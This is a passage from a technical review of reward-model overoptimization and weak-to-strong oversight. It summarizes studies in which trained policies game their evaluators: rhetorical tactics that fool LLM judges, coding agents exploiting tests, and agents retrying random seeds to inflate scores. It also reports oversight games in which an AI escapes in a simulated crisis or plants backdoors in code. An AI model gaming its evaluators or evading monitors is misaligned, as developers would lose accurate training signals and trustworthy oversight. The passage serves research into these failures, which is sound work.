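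More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, evaluators of every size performed little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with evaluator size. Evaluators that predicted held-out comparisons equally well seemed to withstand optimization about equally well, whether their accuracy came from size or from data, but Gao and colleagues call this evidence weak.

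They also compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter evaluator. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between score and gold score was nearly identical, although they had thought the larger policy might exploit the evaluator sooner. A 3-billion-parameter evaluator gave similar results. This may be because a larger policy models the human demonstrations better but does not search harder for the evaluator's errors. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, although *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that wrongly credited criteria grew at a comparable rate for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

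The choice of gold evaluator limits all these findings. The gold evaluator and the evaluators under test were similar neural networks, so they may share errors that a person would notice. The experiments also leave out any difference between what raters prefer and what people really want. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

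### KL penalties and repeated retraining

Developers often add a KL penalty to reinforcement learning to prevent overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle at a lower KL divergence, but it did not change the gold score at any given divergence. Stopping an unpenalized run early would have worked equally well. The penalty also raised the evaluator's score at the same divergence, which widened the gap between score and quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

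Raychev, Lile and Rafailov's *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports better results with weaker KL penalties. The researchers used online DPO, in which an LLM judge repeatedly compares pairs of new answers from the current policy, to train policies to write stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on readers' votes for human-written stories, provided gold ratings on a chess-style scale. Making the penalty 50 times weaker raised the peak gold rating from below 400 to above 1,100. The strongly penalized policies had apparently stopped well short of the point where more pressure does harm, but the surviving KL records are too heavily smoothed to show where that point is.

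Another remedy is to retrain the evaluator on the policy's latest answers. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh evaluator each time. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(a − b × ln(d/k)), so the total is

gain = d(a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

Retraining over k rounds adds b × d × ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, the total gain is 1.2 with one round and 4.0 with four. The benefit comes entirely from delaying the downturn, because retraining does not change a, and so does not change the loss due to noise. The formula cannot hold for very large k, because it would allow unlimited gains from retraining alone.

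Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of retraining with a small policy of 410 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold evaluator. Overoptimization shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvements diminished after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Training each new evaluator on the comparisons from all the rounds so far worked best. Restarting the policy from its original state each round was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from an overoptimized version often failed to recover. These results cast doubt on the assumption that every round starts afresh, but they do not test the formula's numbers, because each round was a full training run and not a fraction of one.

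### Training without a separate evaluator

DPO can also learn from a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model or judge. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality still rises and then falls as the limit on KL divergence loosens. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven strengths of the limit for each method. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to those in the dataset. Under loose limits, the best results often came after a quarter of a single pass through the data.

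Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but do not favor either of Gao and colleagues' formulas over the other.

Policy size mattered more than it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its original distribution and overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant. The results do not directly conflict, because in DPO the policy also acts as an implicit reward model. Enlarging the policy therefore also enlarges the evaluator, whereas Gao and colleagues changed only the policy.

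A policy can go wrong even without an outside evaluator to exploit. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favors A over B and one that favors B over A. DPO's training objective depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, so any policy that gives them equal probability is optimal. Such a policy could give each a probability of one half, or it could give both almost none and put nearly all of it on C, which appears in no comparison. On a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three methods shifted substantial probability to answers outside the data.

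### How much pressure a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of ln M and the KL divergence.

Suppose the quality of possible answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them suit any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. One can do no better than choose the best of those 2pM answers, which by the earlier formula for the normal maximum gains at most about σ√(2 ln(2pM)). The gain also cannot exceed σ√(2 × KL), however good the evaluator is. More pressure is therefore useful only until the KL divergence reaches roughly ln(pM).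 In this model, ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and learned evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the learned evaluators on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, and used them to select from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. With error-free comparisons, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a line in M explained only 57% for the smallest evaluator. As M grows 500-fold, √(ln M) rises by only about 40%. The slow growth is more certain than the square-root form, because a line in ln M fitted the smallest evaluator's results almost equally well.

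The theory limits the gain in quality but does not explain why quality falls under too much pressure. The limit levels off once the information in the data is used up, and so would the quality achieved with an evaluator that used the data perfectly. Quality declines only if the evaluator gives high scores to bad answers, as reward models do when they extrapolate wrongly.

### Evaluators that reason before scoring

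A developer can also use computing power to improve the scores instead of generating more candidates. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) compared reward models that score an answer directly with reasoning models that write out an analysis first, in some cases checking each step of the answer separately. The evaluators chose among answers from three language models on seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and programming. With a similar amount of computing power, reasoning evaluators that chose the best of 8 answers matched or beat direct evaluators that chose the best of 64.

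Overoptimization was also less severe with reasoning evaluators than with direct ones. The direct evaluators did especially badly on code, where drawing more candidates often made the selected program worse. But the reasoning evaluators chose from only 8 candidates, which is about 1.2 nats of selection pressure, while the direct evaluators chose from 64, which is about 3.2. The reasoning evaluators might also have failed with larger pools. The study's conclusion is that reasoning partly mitigates the problem.

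In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold evaluator more often on human-written stories than judges that answered immediately, but this advantage did not carry over to training policies. In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained by the immediate-answer judges reached higher peak gold ratings. Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more between their peak and the end of training, an average of 130 rating points compared with 60. However, the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the gold evaluator answered immediately, which may have favored judges that did the same. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the immediate-answer group only 42 times.

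Evaluator size had a clearer effect. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, immediate-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak gold ratings of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger evaluators can withstand more pressure.

### Why KL cannot compare methods

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning select for score to different degrees at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a given gain, and that its quality also began to decline at a higher KL divergence. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each update starts from an already changed policy.

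Some changes to a policy increase its KL divergence from the original policy without affecting the score. Suppose training makes a policy always use an opening phrase that it previously used half the time, and the phrase doesn't affect the score. This adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent habits of this kind add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 adds, without any selection for score. Conversely, Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score enormously with almost no KL divergence.

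*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the largest average score gain possible at each KL divergence, for any distribution of scores, and estimates it from the original policy's answers. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. A policy trained to a KL divergence of 6 nats may therefore have put less pressure on the evaluator's errors than best-of-1,000 at the same KL divergence. A KL limit that is safe for reinforcement learning could be too loose for best-of-n.

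When best-of-n and reinforcement learning use the same evaluator, the evaluator's score is a better basis for comparing them. Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against evaluator score, and the two methods' curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still had a larger gap between score and quality at first, but it reached a higher peak gold score.

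## Why a weak evaluator could do worse against a stronger model

A weak evaluator is less capable at a task than the policy it judges, as when a small language model grades a larger model's proofs. In the formulas for the optimizer's curse, the effect depends on how much the candidates differ in quality, how much the evaluator's errors differ between candidates, and how quality and error are related. The formulas contain no term for capability, so a capability gap can worsen the curse only by changing one of these. It could do so in several ways, each requiring a different assumption.

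### The mistakes that remain

A more capable policy may stop making the mistakes that the evaluator can detect but still make mistakes it usually misses. Suppose an evaluator accepts 90% of correct answers, 5% of answers with obvious mistakes and 80% of answers with subtle mistakes. The table shows the results for two hypothetical models.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 40% | 60% |
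| Answers with obvious mistakes | 50% | 5% |
| Answers with subtle mistakes | 10% | 35% |
| False-positive rate | 17.5% | 71% |
| Correct share of accepted answers | 77% | 66% |
| Gain from selection | 37 points | 6 points |

On average, the evaluator accepts 36 correct and 10.5 wrong answers out of every 100 from the weaker model, and 54 correct and about 28 wrong out of every 100 from the stronger one. The stronger model's answers are therefore 20 percentage points more accurate before selection but 12 points less accurate after it. The evaluator accepts each kind of answer at the same rate as before, but its overall false-positive rate quadruples because most of the stronger model's mistakes are subtle. As with any pass/fail evaluator, drawing more answers would not raise the share of accepted answers that are correct.

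The result depends on what replaces the obvious mistakes. The stronger model's rate of obvious mistakes is 45 percentage points lower, with 20 of those points becoming correct answers and 25 becoming subtle mistakes. If all 45 points became correct answers, 85% of answers would be correct before selection and 90% after it, so selection would add only 5 points. The stronger model's accepted answers are worse than the weaker model's only if fewer than about 32 of the 45 points become correct answers. Removing obvious mistakes makes selection less useful, but it makes the selected answers worse only if subtle mistakes become more common relative to correct answers.

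Real models' mistakes change in a similar way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems and check each other's solutions without seeing the reference answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. Nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern, which also appeared in general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Correct answers from stronger models were only slightly more likely to pass than those from weaker ones.

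Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of errors the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. A separate LLM judge found fewer surface errors in the stronger models' answers, which supports this explanation.

Filtering therefore helped weak and medium models most. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B, but only 2.5 points less accurate after GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers. Unlike in the invented example, the weaker model did not overtake the stronger one. GPT-4o, the better checker, improved accuracy on the strongest models' answers only slightly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B did.

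### Candidates that look alike

A stronger policy may also write candidates that look about equally good. In the normal model, suppose the quality differences the evaluator can detect and the evaluator's errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so reliability is 0.5. If a better policy halves those differences and the errors stay the same, reliability falls to 0.2. With 16 candidates, the true gain from selection drops from 1.25 to 0.39, while the overstatement rises from 1.25 to 1.58. The winner is still better than an average candidate, so this mechanism does not make selection harmful.

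The assumption is that the evaluator's errors don't shrink along with the visible differences. They might shrink if, for example, they come mainly from a preference for long answers and the better policy's answers are all of similar length. If the standard deviations of the errors and the visible differences both halve, reliability stays at 0.5.

The true quality of a policy's answers can become more varied as the policy improves. When answers are either right or wrong and a fraction p are right, the variance of quality is p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. A policy that improves from 5% to 50% correct on a problem therefore gives the evaluator more real variation to detect. The variation falls as accuracy rises from 50% toward 100%.

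### Unfamiliar answers and faster exploitation

A reward model learns from a sample of answers, usually written by earlier policies. A stronger policy may use methods or notation missing from this sample, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This is the situation behind extremal Goodhart, but it can arise without a capability gap, because an equally capable policy with an unusual style could require just as much extrapolation.

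Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measured how well reward models perform on unfamiliar data. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on preference labels from much smaller reward models (the supervisors). One Qwen model, trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on new examples from that dataset but by only 0.5 points on a different dataset. Another Qwen model, trained with a different method on different safety data, did slightly worse than its supervisor on the Anthropic data. These tests varied the dataset, not the capability of the policy writing the answers, so they show only that reward models can be fragile outside their training data.

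A stronger policy may also find the evaluator's persistent errors sooner. Suppose the evaluator scores some kind of wrong answer higher than correct ones. In the idealized training described earlier, such answers become common about twice as fast if the policy initially produces them one time in 100 rather than one time in 10,000. This applies only if the stronger policy is initially more likely to produce the overrated answers or is better at inferring what the evaluator rewards.

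There is some evidence that capability matters. In one environment that *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied, exploitation appeared only in models that were above a certain size and had shown, in direct tests, that they could reason about the evaluator's weaknesses. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, 13.9% of the time. That comparison concerns training more than capability, and the survey draws no general conclusion from it about the effect of scale. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, policies of two sizes had almost the same gap between score and quality.

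A judge may also miss a mistake because it would make the same one. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, and that LLM judges favor models similar to themselves. This problem could be more severe for a judge as capable as the policy than for a weak one. A stronger judge might therefore catch some errors that a weak judge misses, but miss others because it shares them with the policy.

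### How a better policy makes a verifier uninformative

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows that a verifier can appear to deteriorate just because the policy has learned what the verifier checks. In one experiment, an answer to a GSM8K math problem succeeded if it was correct and in the required format. One small neural network scored format and another scored correctness. The researchers then used DPO to train a Qwen2.5 policy on pairs of answers ranked by the sum of the two scores.

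| | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the required format | 42% | 98% |
| Successful answers | 30% | 65% |
| Share of failures in the right format, q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Format verifier's AUC, successes against badly formatted answers | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| Format verifier's AUC, successes against all failures | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Success of best-of-16 | 73% | 67% |

The AUC here compares a random success with a random failure, counting a tie as half. The failure may be badly formatted, or it may have the right format but the wrong answer. Averaging over the two cases gives

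AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross

where q is the share of failures that already have the right format. A_own is the AUC of successes against badly formatted answers, and A_cross is the AUC of successes against well-formatted wrong answers. The format verifier has no basis for separating answers that are all well formatted, so A_cross is about 0.5. As the policy masters the format, q approaches 1 and the overall AUC approaches 0.5. A perfect format check would have A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, and therefore an AUC of 1 − q/2. On the same answers its AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.52.

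The same formula applies to the invented evaluator if q is the share of wrong answers with only subtle mistakes, rather than the share with correct formatting. The evaluator's AUC is 0.925 for correct answers against obvious mistakes and 0.55 for correct answers against subtle ones. Because q rises from 0.17 for the weaker model to 0.875 for the stronger one, the overall AUC falls from 0.86 to 0.60.

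A falling AUC is thus poor evidence that a verifier has become worse at its own check. With q at 0.96, an overall AUC of 0.51 is mathematically compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1. But a falling AUC is also poor evidence that the verifier is fine, because exploitation of the verifier can lower it too. When Cieślak and Łubiński trained a generator of engine designs directly against a verifier, the AUC fell, and the verifier gave the designs a 0.9999 chance of being feasible when only 1.8% were.

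The overall AUC measures how much the verifier can help to choose among the current policy's answers. Selecting the best of 16 answers by the sum of the two scores added 43 points to the original policy's success rate but only 3 points to the trained policy's. The success rate of the selected answers fell from 73% with the original policy to 67% with the trained one, even though the policy had improved and its 16 answers included a success more often. Much of the original policy's gain had come from filtering out badly formatted answers. When answers were selected by the correctness score alone, the best-of-16 success rate instead rose from 58% to 67%.

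A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the verifier on the improved policy's outputs, but this can make the verifier worse. If the new labels record overall success, the verifier learns to predict whether outputs meet all the requirements, not just its own. Even if the labels are right, the new outputs may include too few of the failures the verifier is supposed to catch.

Cieślak and Łubiński tested retraining on a task in which policies designed software for processing heart recordings. The verifier checked whether each design stayed within limits on memory and running time, with an initial AUC of 1.00. After retraining on overall success, its AUC on the original policy's outputs fell to about 0.9 for neural networks and 0.52–0.57 for ensembles of decision trees. When the retrained verifiers filtered the candidates in best-of-16, the chosen designs broke the limits 1 to 6 percentage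 points more often.

Retraining with labels for the verifier's own check kept the AUC above 0.99 in three of four settings, but it fell to 0.77 in the fourth. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original policy kept it at 1.00 in all four. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that reward models do best when trained on comparisons from every round. The verifiers were small, and the researchers did not test retraining on an LLM judge.

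### Learning from a weak supervisor's labels

Researchers first studied large capability gaps in a simpler setting, where the weak model labels a fixed set of examples and the strong model learns from the labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The result is the share of the performance gap that the larger model, or student, recovers:

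gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The gap is the difference between the supervisor's performance and what the student would achieve if it learned from correct labels. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and larger students recovered a smaller share for a given supervisor. When predicting which ChatGPT responses people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10%.

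The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if they copied some of the supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap in reward modeling and 15 more on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

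However, larger students copied the supervisor's errors less than smaller ones did. A larger model seems to have trouble learning a small model's errors from limited data, perhaps because they conflict with what it has already learned. Burns and colleagues reduced this copying further by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

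Later theory explains why a supervisor's accuracy is a poor guide to what a student will learn. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies students that fit a linear function of fixed features. Such a student inherits the errors it can represent with those features and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisor's average squared error is 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a simple neural network that, given plenty of data, corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. This resembles the rise and fall that Burns and colleagues observed.

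Newer methods recover much more of the gap in some settings. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents' best method recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best earlier method the researchers had tuned by hand. The optimizer's curse may have inflated the 97% figure, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some repeatedly tried random seeds to find a lucky one. The best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. Another of the agents' methods gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students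 usually recover less of the gap when the examples they learn from differ from those that trained the supervisor.

### When the learner writes the outputs

A student that learns from fixed examples cannot make its supervisor's errors more frequent, but a policy in reinforcement learning can, because it writes the outputs that the evaluator scores. The abilities that help a strong student resist a weak supervisor's errors could then help a strong policy find its evaluator's errors. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately reward models predicted preferences, but did not study what happened when a policy trained against them.

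Weak supervision can still help when a strong model writes its own outputs. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) first trained a small model by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The researchers then measured how this training changed the probability that the small model gave to each step of the strong model's outputs, and rewarded the strong model for steps that had become more likely. The strong model improved more this way than with the same number of training steps of ordinary reinforcement learning. This case is more favorable than one where a judge scores outputs without checked answers, because the small model's signal came from rewards based on them.

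### A model of the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behavior, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each model has a general capability rating, taken from people's votes on Chatbot Arena, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

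Guard's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the Houdini's game rating minus the Guard's. The Guard's chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

A player's game rating is flat while its general capability is too low for the game, then rises in a straight line, then levels off once more capability no longer helps. On the rising part,

D = c + m_H × gap + (m_H − m_G) × g

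Here g is the Guard's general rating, the gap is the Houdini's general rating minus g, and c reflects which role is easier to begin with. The slopes m_H and m_G measure how much general capability improves play in each role. If c is zero and both slopes are 1, a gap of 400 leaves the Guard with a 9% chance of winning. If both slopes are 0.25, its chance is 36%. The effect of a capability gap therefore depends on the task. When the slopes differ, the Guard's chance at a given gap also changes as both players become more capable.

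Engels and colleagues measured these slopes in four games. They then estimated the chance that a chain of oversight would succeed. In this chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain succeeds only if every step does. The estimates assume the best number of steps for a total gap of 400 points.

| Game | Guard's task | Role that benefits more from capability | Chance of success |
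|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer in a group | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault planted in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is barely better than chance, since a judge picking at random is right half the time. In Wargames, more capable Houdinis hardly did better than weaker ones, but Guards still had a low chance of success because the Houdini's role was easier. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their programs worked as intended. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

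The model describes opponents that researchers instructed to deceive, but the optimizer's curse can occur without any intent to deceive. Engels and colleagues leave tests on reinforcement learning to future work. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, has since compared how well the gap and the judge's own accuracy explain how quickly training exploits a judge.

### Why a stronger policy may exploit an evaluator less

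A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes, so the evaluator has fewer to overrate. Zhou derived a limit for self-play under which the pass rate of a policy that is right 95% of the time can exceed its accuracy by at most 5 percentage points.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger coding models had smaller gaps between score and quality. Agents wrote 30 large programs, from a simple file parser to an operating system kernel. They could see tests of individual features, but not a second set that combined those features. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models, as measured by a general knowledge exam, passed more of the hidden tests, although none passed all of them. The visible tests were equally weak for every model, but the stronger models more often passed them by writing programs that worked.

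This advantage may disappear if developers give stronger models harder work. In SpecBench, the largest gap was 21 percentage points for programs whose reference versions had fewer than 10,000 lines, but 100 points for those with more than 25,000. Another coding benchmark, *EvilGenie* (2025), found no consistent trend. More capable Anthropic reasoning models exploited the tests less, but on ambiguous problems OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 exploited them more often.

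An evaluator may also not need to be as capable as the policy, since checking an answer can be easier than finding one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions to difficult mathematics problems and then check their own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison favors checking, because a model that approved every step would judge the same share correctly as it had written correctly.

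During training, a correct answer may be the easiest way to get a high score. Whether this holds for the stronger model in the invented example depends on why 80% of its subtle mistakes pass. If the evaluator accepts each subtle mistake at random with a probability of 0.8, a subtle mistake receives an average reward of 0.8, while a correct answer receives 0.9. Idealized training then favors correct answers, and 93% of answers are correct once the step sizes η add up to 20. If the errors are instead persistent, meaning that the evaluator always accepts the same four fifths of subtle mistakes and the same nine tenths of correct answers, all accepted answers receive the same reward. Training then eliminates only the rejected answers, and accuracy levels off at 66%, as it does with selection.

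## Experiments with weak judges and stronger policies

When a policy learns to exploit a weak judge, there are two possible explanations, which Wang calls the gap account and the judge account. On the gap account, the damage depends on how capable the policy is relative to the judge. On the judge account, it depends only on how good the judge is, so a weak policy can exploit a bad judge as easily as a strong one can. In simplified form,

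gap account: damage = constant + k × (policy skill − judge skill)

judge account: damage = constant − k × judge skill

Both formulas predict less damage with a better judge, so an experiment that changes only the judge cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ when a more capable policy is paired with the same judge. The damage grows if it depends on the capability gap between policy and judge, but stays the same if it depends only on the judge. It could even shrink if the more capable policy makes fewer mistakes.

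### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, wanted to imitate a future in which each generation of models supervises the training of the next. Their policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. The problems resembled those in the AIME mathematics competition. The judge read each solution without a reference answer and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of favorable votes.

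Flash Lite, the judge, solved about 66% of the problems when it answered them itself. The policy started slightly below that level but overtook the judge during training, reaching 77.3% on held-out problems when its rewards were based on the reference answers.

When the judge's votes were the reward, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also agreed less and less with the truth. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here the judge's verdict and the answer's correctness. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relationship. If a judge accepts nearly every answer, right or wrong, its MCC is low even when its accuracy is high. For example, if 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 90%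 of the wrong ones is right about 70% of the time, but its MCC is only 0.09.

The judge stayed the same throughout training, so its verdicts became less reliable only because the policy's answers changed. The policy learned rhetorical tactics unrelated to the mathematics. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained one of these tactics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

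The policy learned ways of winning the judge's votes that carried over well to new problems. When rewards were based on reference answers, the policy's reward was much higher on training problems than on new ones, but the difference was small when rewards were based on the judge's votes. This contrast was sharper when the policy trained on only a fifth of the problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that mathematical skills are often specific to certain questions, whereas an LLM judge's persistent errors may be similar across questions.

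The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. Both accounts predict this result, because the change lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap. All the runs began with the same policy, so they do not show whether a less capable policy would have done less damage.

### What a trained critic added

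In other runs, the same model learned both to write solutions and to criticize them. The judge read the solution and the critique before voting, and the critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to the 77.3% that the policy reached with true rewards. Accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the higher peak, because a developer without reference answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training there.

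Gentler training may explain part of the persistence. Runs with a critic used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions, so after the same number of steps the policy had been under less pressure to exploit the judge. The comparison of peaks avoids this problem, but it rests on three runs without a critic, four with a critic under varying settings, and one with true rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that the peak with a critic was higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

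In early runs without word limits, the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words, enforced with a penalty, prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. A critic told to be honest and confirm correct solutions still learned to nitpick as much as one told to find fault, because it got no reward for agreeing with the solver. In preliminary tests, using a critic that was not trained alongside the policy was no better than using none.

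With the weakened judge, a critic slowed the exploitation, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as the standard judge with a critique alone. The reply made no difference for the standard judge. A critic therefore lets the judge use some of the policy's own ability, which could offset a capability gap between the judge and the policy.

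How much this helps depends on whether the judge can be persuaded. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic with reference answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so reasonably well. They rewarded another critic for persuading the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

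Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested critics without training in five pairings where the judge solved fewer problems than the policy. In the comparison condition, the judge read the policy's answer and its defense of that answer. The last column shows how much a critic changed the judge's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

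| Task | Policy | Judge | Solved by policy | Solved by judge | Change with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

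The gap in solving ability does not explain which pairings benefited. In programming, the pairing with the largest gap gained nothing, and the one with the smallest gap gained the most. In the three pairings that benefited, the critic reduced the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In these pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings.

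### Crossing policies with judges

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. Each policy was trained against several frozen judges, for 12 pairings in all. The judges saw no reference answer and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first. Wang used four of the judges with both policies, so their results show what happens when only the policy changes.

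Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how far the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) rose, as a share of how far it could have risen:

depth = (FPR − initial FPR) / (1 − initial FPR)

A judge whose FPR rises from 20% to 60% has a depth of 0.5. The table gives the average depth over training steps 101 to 150 and the number of steps before depth reached 0.3.

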